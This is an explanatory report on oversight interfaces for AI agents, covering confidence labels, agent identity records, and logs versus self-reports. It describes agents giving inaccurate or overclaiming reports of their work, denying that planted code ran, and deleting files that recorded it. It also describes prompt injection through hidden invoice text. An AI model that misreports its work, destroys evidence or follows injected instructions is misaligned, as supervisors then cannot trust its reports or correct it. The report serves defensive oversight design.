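Only first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy, but the direct comparison with impersonal hedges showed no significant difference. The results therefore don't show that first-person wording improves accuracy more. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again. They didn't make it seem more humanlike, so the extra caution is hard to attribute to a more human impression.

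The hedges were also random, appearing as often on right answers as on wrong ones, so participants couldn't use them to work out which answers to doubt. The hedges could still prompt people to check. In the first-person group, participants drew on their own internet search for 34% of their answers when the AI hedged, against 23% when it didn't.

The two wordings seem to have worked differently. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% for people who never saw a hedge. Seeing "I'm not sure" a few times apparently made people warier of the system as a whole. The impersonal hedges had more effect on the specific answers that carried them, where agreement fell by about 14 points, compared with 6 points for the first-person version. These comparisons matter for oversight, but they are partly exploratory and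 I wouldn't rely on them heavily.

General wariness is useful when half the answers are wrong. With an invoice agent that is right 98% of the time, it would mostly lead to pointless checks, and a signal that flags particular drafts would help a supervisor more. That is some reason to try the impersonal wording first.

Another weakness of hedges is that people disagree about what they mean. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different openings. They did so 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 88% after "I'm sure it's", but the rates for similar phrases varied widely, with 52% for "I'm pretty sure", 68% for "I'm fairly sure" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses to each phrase, so the exact order may be noise. Still, an agent that chooses freely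 among such phrases will send signals its developers never intended, a problem that a fixed label with a stated meaning avoids.

### How well models know when they are wrong

The simplest way to produce a confidence label is to ask the model how confident it is. The answers should be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the outputs marked 80% are right. They should also discriminate, meaning that right outputs get higher numbers than wrong ones. An agent that is right 90% of the time and marks every output 90% is perfectly calibrated, but its supervisor can't tell from the numbers which drafts to check.

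On short questions, the best models now do fairly well. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of being right and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence on every question would average 0.1875.

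Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103 (lower is better), and a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Larger models within a family tended to do better, which is a problem for companies that run their agents on a small model to save money.

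Agents working on long tasks appear to do much worse. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then had each agent's underlying model review the finished code and estimate the chance that it worked.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | Chance that a success got a higher estimate than a failure |
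|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

The last column measures discrimination, where random guessing would score 50%. Poor discrimination is more worrying than overconfidence, which is easy to correct. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates to fit its actual results, the calibration error fell to almost zero (0.01). But rescaling leaves the estimates in the same order, so it wouldn't help a reviewer decide which code to read first.

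Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs worked better than asking it whether the code was correct. The share of failures that received a confident estimate fell from 72% to 45%, at roughly double the cost per task. Gemini's and Claude's estimates also seemed to separate successes from failures better, though the sample was too small to be sure. GPT's estimates fell for successes and failures alike.

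Other models have the same problem. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 agents were overconfident on all five benchmarks. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six more recent models as financial analysts who had to find facts in a folder of documents. When the folder also held irrelevant documents, the models got between 67.5% and 80.5% of the answers right, and Sánchez reports that they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The study has a single author, who works at a company, and an audit found that some of its conclusions depend on how the grading software marked answers. Still, of these tests, it is the closest to the work of an accounts department.

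The same confidence score can also mean different things from different models. In Sánchez's simpler chart-reading quiz, Gemini 3.1 Pro stated an average confidence of 97.8 and got 84.3% right, while Claude Fable 5 stated 89.3 and got 97.1% right. A supervisor who had learned to check one model's answers less closely at "95" would need to unlearn that habit if the company switched to the other.

Language models may be overconfident partly because developers train them on human preferences and people tend to prefer answers that sound certain, an explanation that *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites from earlier work. If this is right, supervisors who rate an agent's drafts may be training it to leave out signs of uncertainty.

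Designers can estimate whether an agent is likely to be wrong without relying on the model's own statements. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted whether an agent would succeed from patterns inside the model as it chose its actions. This worked better than methods that use only the model's output or the sequence of steps, and it needed no extra questions or repeated runs. They tested it on three fairly small models, and a company that rents a commercial model usually can't use this method because it can't see inside the model. For invoices, ordinary software can often compare the two amounts and report that they differ by €240, without needing the agent's assessment.

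### Percentages, diagrams and highlighted words

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested plain, non-humanlike displays of uncertainty, which the periscope experiment lacked. The 192 participants saw medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw the model's uncertainty, shown as a percentage bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a percentage for each reasoning step, or red highlighting on individual words.

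None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 65.7% without any display and 61.7% with the percentage bar. People also accepted more of the wrong answers with the bar (56%) than without it (47%). Both differences could be due to chance.

The other two displays changed behaviour in ways their designers would not have wanted. Highlighted words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. People who saw the diagram searched the web less and opened the linked sources for about 32% of questions, compared with 56% without a display. They seem to have treated the diagram as a replacement for checking, even though the same model wrote the answer and produced every percentage in the diagram.

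The quality of the signal could account for the whole difference between this result and the periscope study's. SAM's voice always signalled SAM's errors correctly, whereas Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used realistic estimates, which are often overconfident. Neither study tested reliable percentages, or an unreliable voice that participants had learned to take seriously, so together they don't show that voices work and percentages don't.

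Another problem with the highlighting is that it reflects how probable each word was when the model generated it, not how likely the statement is to be true. An invoice agent might give a low probability to an unusual supplier name that it copied correctly, and a high probability to a round total that is wrong. SAM's voice was better in this respect because it marked which of two facts was in doubt. An invoice screen could do the same by marking the amount or the bank details, provided the mark is based on a check of that field.

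### Checking only the "unsure" drafts

Suppose the invoice agent produces 100 drafts, 10 of which are wrong, and labels each draft "sure" or "unsure". The supervisor has time to check about 20 and checks only those marked "unsure". For now, assume the supervisor catches every error in the drafts they check.

| Label | Marked "unsure" | Wrong among "unsure" | Wrong among "sure" | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
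| Perfect, like SAM's informative voice | 10 | 10 (100%) | 0 of 90 | 10 of 10 |
| Good | 20 | 8 (40%) | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | 8 of 10 |
| Poor | 20 | 3 (15%) | 7 of 80 (about 9%) | 3 of 10 |
| Random | 20 | 2 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 10 |

With the good label, reviewers catch four-fifths of the errors by checking a fifth of the drafts. The poor label helps them catch only one more error than they would by choosing drafts at random. The poor label is realistic, since it ranks a correct draft above a wrong one 56% of the time (counting ties as half), which is within the range that Kaddour and colleagues measured for coding agents. They point out that companies may want to accept confident work automatically and send only the rest to people. If a company did this with the poor label, seven wrong payments in every hundred drafts would go out unread.

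Real supervisors miss some errors in the drafts they check. In the ALEX-3 experiment, managers who thought a tool had done the work caught 41% of errors. At that rate, a supervisor using the good label would catch about 3 errors instead of 8, while one reading all 100 drafts would catch about 4. The good label still saves a lot of effort, but a supervisor with 20 drafts to read instead of 100 would need to spend some of the saved time reading them carefully.

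The poor label could truthfully read "unsure: 15% of these are wrong" or "sure: 9% of these are wrong". That would be better than showing only "sure" or "unsure", because a supervisor who saw the 9% would realise that it isn't safe to skip the "sure" drafts. The word "sure" alone hides this risk, and a supervisor is more likely to be persuaded that there is none when an agent called Alex writes "I'm sure this one's fine".

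To measure those rates before showing them, the company needs supervisors to check a few "sure" drafts at random as well as the "unsure" ones. If a supervisor checks only "unsure" drafts, every error they find will have been marked "unsure", so even the poor label will appear to catch every error. With 10 extra checks per batch, five batches would turn up about four errors under the poor label and one under the good label. Those counts are too small to give a precise rate on the screen, but they would give the supervisor grounds to stop relying on the poor label.

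## Identifying the agent: owner, version and permissions

A label such as "sure: 2% of these are wrong" applies only to the agent whose drafts the company checked. If someone replaces the model a week later, the label may stay on the screen even though nobody has measured the new agent's errors. Supervisors therefore need an identity record that shows which agent they are dealing with, who is responsible for it, what it may do and which version is running.

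### Why a name doesn't identify an agent

A colleague's name works as an identifier because it belongs to one person, who does one thing at a time and is still the same person next month. An agent called Alex might be running as hundreds of copies. In September 2026, Anthropic put the number of agents running at once on one of its internal platforms at about 30,000. Looking at each of them for one minute would take 500 hours. If they all had the same name, a supervisor told that "Alex did it" would not know where to look, and 30,000 different names would be no easier to work with.

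Copies of the same agent can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions or because an attacker has hijacked one of them. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of a system, which for a chatbot roughly means one chat session. When a supplier reports a duplicate payment, the company has to find the instance responsible among perhaps two hundred that ran that morning.

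An agent can also keep the same name when its underlying model changes. Chan and colleagues think a system's identifier should change whenever the model does, so ChatGPT running on GPT-4 would have a different identifier from ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. They would also give a fine-tuned system (one trained further on extra examples) a new identifier, with a link back to the original.

Several agents may also share one task. One might read a scanned invoice, a second match it to an order and a third draft the payment. If the first agent misreads €1,180 as €7,180 and the draft arrives under the name "Alex", stopping "Alex" may leave the first agent running and misreading the next invoice.

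A functional name such as "Invoice matching" has the same weaknesses, because many copies of an agent can share it and it can stay the same when the model changes. The remedy is a fixed identifier beside the name. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a system for managing agents, has both a display name that people can change and an identifier that stays the same. With such an identifier, a company could call its agent Alex and still keep track of it, but the doubts about Alex's role and about who feels responsible for the work would remain.

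### What the record should show

The table gives an invented record for the invoice agent, with the decision that each field supports.

| Field | Example | Decision it supports | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique identifier | Agent IM-07, run 8817 | Which run to stop or investigate | The supervisor stops the wrong copy, or all of them |
| Model and version | Model A, instructions version 14 | Whether past error rates still apply | The supervisor relies on another model's record |
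| Accountable owner | Maria Lind, head of accounts payable | Whom to ask for a change in the agent's work | Reports of errors reach nobody who can act on them |
| Started by | Nightly schedule | Whether anyone authorised this run | A run that an outsider triggered looks routine |
| Task | Match today's invoices to orders | Whether an action belongs to the job | An edit to a supplier's bank details looks normal |
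| Permitted tools and data | May read orders and draft payments | How closely to check | The supervisor misjudges how much harm an error could do |
| Limits | €5,000 a draft, 200 drafts a day | When a person should take over | A misplaced decimal point becomes a large payment |
| Current state | Waiting for approval | Whether there is still time to step in | The supervisor tries to stop a finished action |
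| Parent and child agents | Started by Month-end close; uses Scan reader | Where an error began and what else to stop | Child agents carry on after the parent stops |

The last two columns are inferences from the supervisor's job, because direct evidence from users is missing. Chan and colleagues did not test their identifiers on users, and Microsoft's guide to agent identities explains the fields but does not report whether seeing them improves people's decisions. Chan and colleagues also worry that people could ignore an identifier, as internet users sometimes ignore signs that a website is untrustworthy.

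A full record could do harm. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw a diagram of the AI's reasoning opened fewer sources, and nine neatly completed fields might similarly reassure a supervisor into checking less. It therefore seems sensible, though this layout is a guess, to show the agent's current state, its limits and any recent version change next to the approve button, and to put the rest one click away.

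The closest thing to user evidence is six interviews with German officials by Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*. Drawing on other work by Chan, they treat visibility into agents' activity as a precondition for stepping in when an agent misbehaves. They recommend designing oversight interfaces with non-technical staff and in the staff's own terms, since officials usually can't translate technical measurements into what their duties require. For an accounts clerk, "may draft payments but not release them" is better than the name of a software permission. However, the interviews were about how agencies govern technology, and no one tested a display.

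The permissions and limits fields should also distinguish authority, meaning what an organisation allows an agent to do, from the technical access that makes it possible. Holmström (2026) draws this distinction in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* and proposes a "delegation contract", an internal record of an agent's purpose, permissions and level of independence, the evidence it needs before acting, and when it must stop. In his example, an agent that answers billing questions must never waive a fee without human approval.

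If the rule against waiving fees exists only in the agent's written instructions, the agent may still be able to waive a fee, and the rule holds only as long as the model follows it. If the billing system rejects fee waivers from the agent's account, the waiver will fail even if the model makes a mistake. Both limits would appear on a screen as "cannot waive fees", so the record should say which limits other software enforces.

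### The people behind an agent

The label "owner" is ambiguous in an oversight interface. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* defines owners as technical administrators who manage an agent's configuration, and the sponsor as the person accountable for the agent's purpose and access. Microsoft requires at least one sponsor for each agent identity but makes owners optional, and an owner can be software. An interface that copied the owner field might therefore show a technician, a program or nobody, instead of the accountable sponsor.

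Even the sponsor field can be vague, because Microsoft allows a group as a sponsor. "Accounts Payable Team" is less useful than "Maria Lind", since each team member can assume that someone else will deal with a problem. The ALEX-3 experiment suggests that presenting an agent as an employee may shift accountability away from its supervisor, which is a reason to make the human's name at least as prominent as the agent's.

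Sponsors also have some power over their agents. In a Microsoft demonstration, the sponsor has to approve an agent's requests for more access, and each request needs a business justification. But Microsoft compares agents to a school of fish, expects companies to have thousands or perhaps millions of them, and concludes that "manual oversight isn't possible". Its software can change an agent's sponsor automatically, so someone may become the sponsor of four hundred agents without ever having looked at any of them. The record could at least expose this problem by showing when the sponsor last reviewed the agent.

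The person who started a run may be yet another person. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people commonly give agents their own passwords and other credentials. If Omar in purchasing does this, the agent's drafts appear in the log under his name, and an auditor can't tell which actions were his. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. When an agent acts for a signed-in user, Microsoft's system issues a credential that names the user as the subject and the agent as the actor. A supervisor's screen could show this as "Invoice matching, for Omar".

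### What existing schemes record, and who reads it

These schemes serve different readers, and the identifiers that Chan and colleagues propose are mainly for the online services an agent uses and for people who investigate incidents. Suppose a faulty agent sends spam through five services. Each service can block it, but the agent uses different access credentials on each, so the deployer, the organisation running the agent, may not realise that the five complaints concern the same one. A shared identifier lets the deployer find that agent and shut it down. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares such identifiers to the process numbers in an operating system, which allow someone to monitor or restrict one running program without affecting the others.

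Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets agents from different vendors work together. Its goals include letting agents discover each other's capabilities, according to Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, so each agent publishes an agent card, a small file that describes the agent. *A2A agent cards*, from specification.website, dates version 1.0 of the protocol to March 2026 and describes adoption as early.

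| | Proposed instance identifier | A2A agent card | Microsoft agent identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it identifies | One instance, roughly a chat session | An agent that other agents can contact | The account an agent uses to sign in |
| Version | Changes with the model | Required, for the agent as a whole | Not among the basic components |
| Who answers for it | May name the deployer, or the user where stakes are high | Provider, optional | Sponsor, required |
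| What the agent may do | Can link to a description of the system | Lists skills, not permissions | Permissions, partly inherited from a template |
| Parent and child agents | Links to both | No field | Links to the template only |
| Main readers | Services and investigators | Other agents | Administrators and access-control software |

The card's version number may stay the same when the model changes. specification.website advises providers to update it when an agent's skills, capabilities or address change, so a provider who followed only that advice could replace the model, keep everything else and not update the number. The list of mandatory fields in specification.website's *A2A agent cards* also omits the provider, so a card can be complete without identifying who runs the agent. Google Cloud's *AgentCard*, a trimmed version for the company's own platform, has no provider field. A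 card without a provider may be enough for a program looking for a translation service, but a supervisor would need to know whom to contact.

Microsoft comes closest to what a supervisor needs, but different people see different parts of its record. The display name appears in everyday programs such as Teams and Outlook, while the sign-in logs are in an administration portal that requires at least a "Reports Reader" role. An accounts clerk could therefore see only the display name, which anyone with the right access can change.

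Administrators can also manage many copies of an agent together, because every agent identity comes from a template called a blueprint. In Microsoft's example, sales teams for different regions each have their own agent, and all appear in the portal as "Sales Assistant Agents". An administrator can disable them all or remove a permission from all of them in one step. This is the right control if the template is at fault. If only the South American agent has gone wrong, disabling the group also stops agents that were working properly, so the supervisor needs the individual identifier as well.

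No common standard settles these questions yet. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST paper from February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask which facts are essential to an agent's identity, whether the identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and how to bind it to the person who approves an action. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a conference talk due in November, Galluzzo (2026) reports over 600 formal responses to the paper and says a project to demonstrate solutions is still planned. The NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, offers a summary of the comments and asks for more on its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which now calls the software "SI agents", for "Super Intelligence".

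The project's first stage covers agents inside a company but not external agents from untrusted sources. It would therefore not cover a supplier's billing agent that contacts the accounts department, even though clerks there know less about that agent than about the company's own agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether identity schemes for agents would work in practice or at scale.

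### A verified identity and a trust badge

A record helps only if it belongs to the agent beside it. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks on an identifier:

- Someone alters it on its way to the reader.
- Someone forges one in another organisation's name.
- Someone attaches a genuine one to a different agent.

Encrypted connections protect against the first. A digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, protects against the second by showing who issued the record. To protect against the third, the issuer has to tie the record cryptographically to the agent's output, so that software can detect if anyone moves the record elsewhere.

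An identity is verified when software has carried out such checks. A badge alone doesn't prove that this has happened, because an agent can print a green tick in its own message without any check. An A2A card can also have a reassuring icon and no signature, since specification.website lists both as optional. The oversight interface should therefore draw the badge itself, in a part of the screen where agents can't write, and only after a successful check.

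Some common credentials don't prove identity. NIST points out that anyone who obtains an API key or a bearer token can use it. Companies often leave these credentials unprotected in configuration files and logs. Someone who copied the invoice agent's token could submit drafts under the agent's name. Newer methods reduce this risk by requiring the sender to prove possession of a secret key. Chan and colleagues still advise investigators not to treat an identifier as conclusive, because a stolen one could lead them to accuse an innocent user.

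Even a sound identity check cannot show whether an agent has been manipulated. For example, an invoice could contain hidden text that instructs the agent to change the supplier's bank details, an attack known as prompt injection. If the agent follows the instruction, every identity check still succeeds because it is the real "Invoice matching" agent, signed in with its own key. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on security guidance for agents, describes compromised agents that could approve payments while appearing legitimate in audit logs. A better identity badge would not help against this attack, but checking the bank details against the supplier record would.

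A genuine record may also be out of date. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI released new versions of GPT-4 but, as of April 2024, had not updated the system card, the document that describes the model and its risks. "Identity checked at 09:14" is therefore better wording for a badge than "Verified" or "Trusted", because it describes only what the software checked, not the drafts. Some supervisors may still take it to mean that the drafts are correct.

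### The invoice agent before and after a model update

Suppose the company replaces the invoice agent's model over a weekend. The name and icon stay the same, so a supervisor who saw only those would notice nothing on Monday. The record shows what has changed:

| Field | Friday | Monday | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and identifier | Invoice matching, IM-07 | Same | Nothing |
| Model | Model A | Model B | Everything the company measured on Model A |
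| Instructions | Version 14 | Same | Whether Model B follows them, especially the prohibitions |
| Accountable owner | Maria Lind | Same | Whether she approved the update |
| Access | Orders, payment drafts | Orders, payment drafts, supplier emails | Why the agent can now read emails |
| Limit | €5,000 a draft, enforced by the payment system | Same | Nothing, as the limit applies whatever the model does |
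| Acts without approval | Asks suppliers for missing order numbers | Nothing for now | Whether its messages are still accurate |
| Confidence label | "Sure: 2% wrong" | "Sure: not yet measured" | A random sample of "sure" drafts |
| Errors found | 12 in 600 checks | None in 0 checks | New drafts, counted separately |
| Child agent | Scan reader 3.1 | Same | Whether Model B handles its output correctly |

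It is easy to overlook that the unchanged instructions can have a different effect on a different model. The same update also gave the agent access to emails, a change unrelated to the model, which gives outsiders another way to send it text. Holmström lists both a model update and a new integration as reasons to recertify an agent, which means deciding again what it may do. Suspending the agent's permission to message suppliers without approval fits his view that each increase in independence is a new authorisation decision.

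A separate error count for each model helps the supervisor notice when a new model makes more mistakes. Suppose Model A got 12 of 600 drafts wrong, or 2%, and its replacement, Model B, gets 10% wrong. After 50 checks of Model B, the supervisor will have found about 5 errors. If the screen adds them to the old total, it shows 17 errors in 650 checks, or 2.6%, and the agent appears to be doing fine. A separate count would show 5 errors in 50 checks, or 10%.

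The number of checks needed depends on which error rate the company wants to rule out. If a model gets a share *p* of its drafts wrong, and the supervisor catches every error in the drafts they check, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 10% error rate, that chance falls below 5% after 29 checks, so 29 checks without an error are fairly good evidence that Model B's error rate is below 10%. Ruling out an error rate of 2% or more to the same standard takes 149 checks. A supervisor who catches only 41% of errors, the rate in the ALEX-3 experiment's tool group, would need 72 checks to rule out the 10% rate. The screen should show the number of checks beside the result, because finding no errors in five checks is very weak evidence.

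The company could save some of this effort by running Model B on the 600 invoices that people have already checked and comparing its drafts with the correct ones before the update goes live. The 588 invoices that Model A got right need testing as much as the 12 it got wrong, because a new model can fail where the old one succeeded. This test won't show how Model B handles a new supplier's layout, so people will still need to check some new drafts.

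On Monday morning, the queue may still contain drafts that Model A wrote on Friday. If the screen shows only the version now running, the supervisor will judge those drafts by the wrong record. Each draft should therefore be labeled with the versions of both the agent that wrote it and the scan reader, since the scan reader may be updated next month while everything else on the invoice agent's record stays the same.

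## Conversation with the agent or a record of its actions

Version labels on a draft show which agent wrote it, but not how. A supervisor can find out by asking the agent or reading the summary it writes at the end of a run, or by reading a record of the run's actions, changes and alerts. Asking is quicker, but the answer comes from the same model that may have made a mistake.

### What the agent writes and what software records

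The two kinds of evidence often appear on the same screen. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a coding agent's trace as a series of tool calls, with their arguments and results, mixed with commentary in ordinary language. A tool call is the model's request to another program, such as "open invoice 114". The software around the model carries out the request and can record it. The model writes the commentary, the plan and the final report. So a plan is part of the agent's account even when the interface shows it next to the log, and the agent may not follow it.

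An agent's account of its work takes seconds to read, and the supervisor can ask follow-up questions. It may also explain why the agent matched an invoice to one order instead of another, which a bare list of tool calls does not. But the account can leave out or misstate what happened.

*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) compares agents' final reports with independent logs. The agents worked in folders containing a planted file with the same name as a module their programs needed, so a program could load the planted code by mistake. This code ran in 62 trials. In 46 of them, the agent's text showed awareness of a risk at some point, but only 13 final reports mentioned the security problem. In three of those 13, the agent wrongly denied that the code had run, including in one trial where the log recorded 19 executions. In many of these trials, a supervisor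 who read only the final report would have missed a warning that the agent had written down earlier.

It is harder to say how often agents give inaccurate self-reports in ordinary work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the misalignment episodes found. Because that is a share of misalignment episodes rather than of all reports, a supervisor can't use it to estimate how likely any one report is to be wrong.

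A report can also be false even though the action it describes really happened. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) finds that the main gap is between what an agent did and the broader outcome its report claims. In one case, an agent ran a linter, a program that looks for mistakes in code, and filtered the output down to a line giving the number of files checked and the time taken, which is evidence that the linter ran but not that the code was clean.

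Logs also have problems, most obviously their length. *HANSEL* (2026) describes a shopping agent that keeps refining its searches and switching between pages without making progress. The trace includes every click, scroll and comment, even though none contributed to the answer.

A log may also be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) examines the common claim that "every external action is logged". To support it, a company has to compare the log with an independent record that every relevant action must reach. For the invoice agent, that could be the payment system's list of drafts. The log and the list should contain the same drafts, but even if they do, an action could have bypassed both.

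Reviewers need a log as well as the finished files, because some agents in the planted-code trials deleted or overwrote the file that would have shown that the code had run. The log should therefore be stored where the agent can't edit it.

### A missing check in a summary and in a log

The invoice agent's spending report, with its total €900 too low, is a useful example. Suppose it covers September's packaging costs and the agent's summary reads: "I've gone through all fourteen invoices and put the September report together. I checked the totals, and it's ready to send." The software's record of the same run looks like this:

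| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Opened the September packaging folder | 14 files |
| 09:02 | Read each file | 14 amounts |
| 09:03 | Wrote the report | Total given as €41,300 |
| 09:04 | Saved the report | Version 1 |
| 09:04 | Marked the task as finished | Waiting for approval |

The record contains no calculation. A supervisor who notices this can add up the fourteen amounts and get €42,200. The statement "I checked the totals" could still be true, because the model may have compared the figures in the text it generated, which wouldn't appear as an action. But the supervisor has no result of that check to inspect.

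A skipped calculation is hard to spot in the log because the evidence is a missing row. The supervisor has to know that the calculation should come before the report and still be checking for it on the fortieth report of the day. If the company lists the checks that each kind of task requires, ordinary software can compare the list with the log, and the interface can display "Sum of invoices: not run" beside the approve button.

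To check the totals, the supervisor can ask the agent to add up the fourteen amounts in a spreadsheet, then inspect both the new action and its result. This is more useful than asking "Did you check the totals?", because the agent might reply with an apology or another assurance. A chat box is therefore useful in an oversight interface for giving instructions, even if the supervisor doesn't rely on the agent's reports about its own work.

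The total may be right even though the log shows no calculation, since a model can get a sum right without a separate check. A logged calculation wouldn't be enough to confirm the total, because the agent might have added up only thirteen of the invoices. The record also needs to show what went into the calculation.

### What supervisors want from the AI

Some people who oversee an AI system would like to talk to it. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held co-design workshops with 12 people, in four groups of three, who had experience of grading in psychology or computer science. Each group first had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for two exercises with 41 student answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. In a second session, the groups designed their ideal oversight interface on paper.

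Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's grade, which they found inefficient. Some groups later left out the "accept" button for individual answers because they thought it would draw them back into grading. They preferred to sort the answers and focus on unusual or borderline cases.

Three of the four groups wanted the AI to appear as a colleague they could discuss its grades with. One added a chatbot with a humanlike name and appearance. Another drew a penguin that would dance or smile when a good student answer came up. Participants hoped these exchanges would help them understand the AI's decisions and improve the grading, and some thought the exchanges would make the work more enjoyable. They also wanted to share responsibility with the AI, although a member of one of these groups had said that somebody should be responsible for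 a grade and "we can't say it is the AI".

The researchers warn that humanlike exchanges with an AI may increase bias and lead people to rely on it too much or become attached to it. This warning comes from earlier research. The workshops produced paper designs, and nobody measured whether a chatbot or a penguin changed how many grading errors people caught. The penguin still illustrates the risk of bias. It would smile when the system judged an answer to be good, so the supervisor might see the AI's verdict before reading the answer.

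In the tutor study by Faas and colleagues, by contrast, the eight tutors expressed no wish for a relationship with the AI learning assistant during the two workshops, so the researchers didn't add any feature to encourage one. The tutors wanted more contact with students and with each other. When a redesigned interface let them share interesting conversations with fellow tutors, one said it created "a sense of community". But in the questionnaire afterwards, all but one rated the oversight task as equally or less relational than before.

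The tutors may have needed less company from the AI because the rest of their job involved teaching people. They also had months of experience with the task, whereas the workshop participants were imagining an interface after a 20-minute trial. Neither study is large enough to show what most supervisors want, but together they suggest that designers can help supervisors who want company by connecting them with one another, without making the agent more humanlike.

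The tutors' main evidence was the conversation log. This assistant's job was to talk to students, so the log was also a record of its actions. The course produced 2,493 interactions. If each was a separate conversation, the required minimum of five reviews per tutor per week would have covered about 480 of them over twelve weeks, or roughly a fifth.

Even with a full transcript, tutors disagreed about what counted as a mistake. One realised they had treated something as a problem in one chat and its opposite as a problem in another. The researchers conclude that someone in charge has to decide how the assistant should behave, because an interface can only display a standard that someone has already set. An invoice agent's payments are easier to judge because each amount can be checked against the order, but its emails to suppliers would raise the same difficulty as the tutors' chats.

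The tutors suggested grouping similar conversations and giving feedback on a whole group at once. The researchers add that software could summarise each group, but that this depends on how accurate the summaries are. If a language model writes them, the supervisor is again reading a model's account instead of the record.

### Checking an agent's work against its own words

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each. The developers had both kinds of evidence available. They trusted plans and test results, and also skimmed the agent's explanations and change summaries. One said they could read the reasoning alongside the work and see that the agent "did the right thing based on what it said". This comparison can catch an agent that contradicts itself, but not one that misunderstood the task from the start and described its work accordingly. Another developer estimated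 that the agent was wrong about its reasons 10% of the time while sounding very confident.

Some developers asked the agent for still more output. One had it diagram how data moved through the finished code, which helped with large changes. The same developer gave two different agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is better evidence than a single agent's assurance, provided the two don't tend to make the same mistakes. Developers also tended to trust the agent when working with an unfamiliar programming language or library, where they were least able to check its work.

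Conversation seems to have been most useful before the run. Developers questioned a draft plan, asking for instance why the agent wanted two classes in the code where one might do, and revised it with the agent. The supervisor is then judging a proposal and can reject a bad reason. After the run, the supervisor often wants to know what the agent did, and the record can be a better source for that than conversation. An accounts supervisor might similarly discuss with the agent how to treat partial deliveries, then check the log to see what it did.

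The interviews don't show how many errors people miss by taking any of these shortcuts. The researchers call the shortcuts necessary because the systems produce more than people can review, which is fair. A designer can still change which shortcut is easiest by showing the results of the agent's actions where its explanation would otherwise be.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

In an experiment reported in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) put an agent's plan and its actions side by side. They recruited 22 people for remote sessions of about an hour, and each person completed 16 tasks on imitation shopping, social media and video sites. Every site contained one manipulative design, or dark pattern, such as a pre-ticked box for consent to data sharing or an extra item slipped into the basket. The researchers didn't tell participants that the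 study was about dark patterns.

Participants did eight tasks alone. For the other eight, they watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. The recordings showed the agent's plan as text in one panel and its actions in the other. Participants could pause a recording, and they signaled approval by letting it continue or disagreement by skipping it.

Averaged over the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time alone and 85% of the time when supervising. The rate rose for ten designs, stayed the same for four and fell for two. The paper's text counts the four ties as improvements, giving 14 of 16 tasks. The 22 people were split between the two conditions, so each rate is based on only about eleven people.

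Part of the improvement probably came from the agent. When Tang and colleagues had tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided eleven of the designs and stopped to ask for confirmation at the other five. At those five, participants avoided the manipulation 54% of the time when supervising the agent, compared with 33% when working alone. Supervision therefore seems to have helped with the designs the agent did not avoid by itself, but supervising participants still accepted the manipulation almost half the time.

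Supervision also narrowed people's attention. When supervising the agent, they reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent had chosen. One participant said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." An action log would also leave out the alternatives if it listed only what the agent selected.

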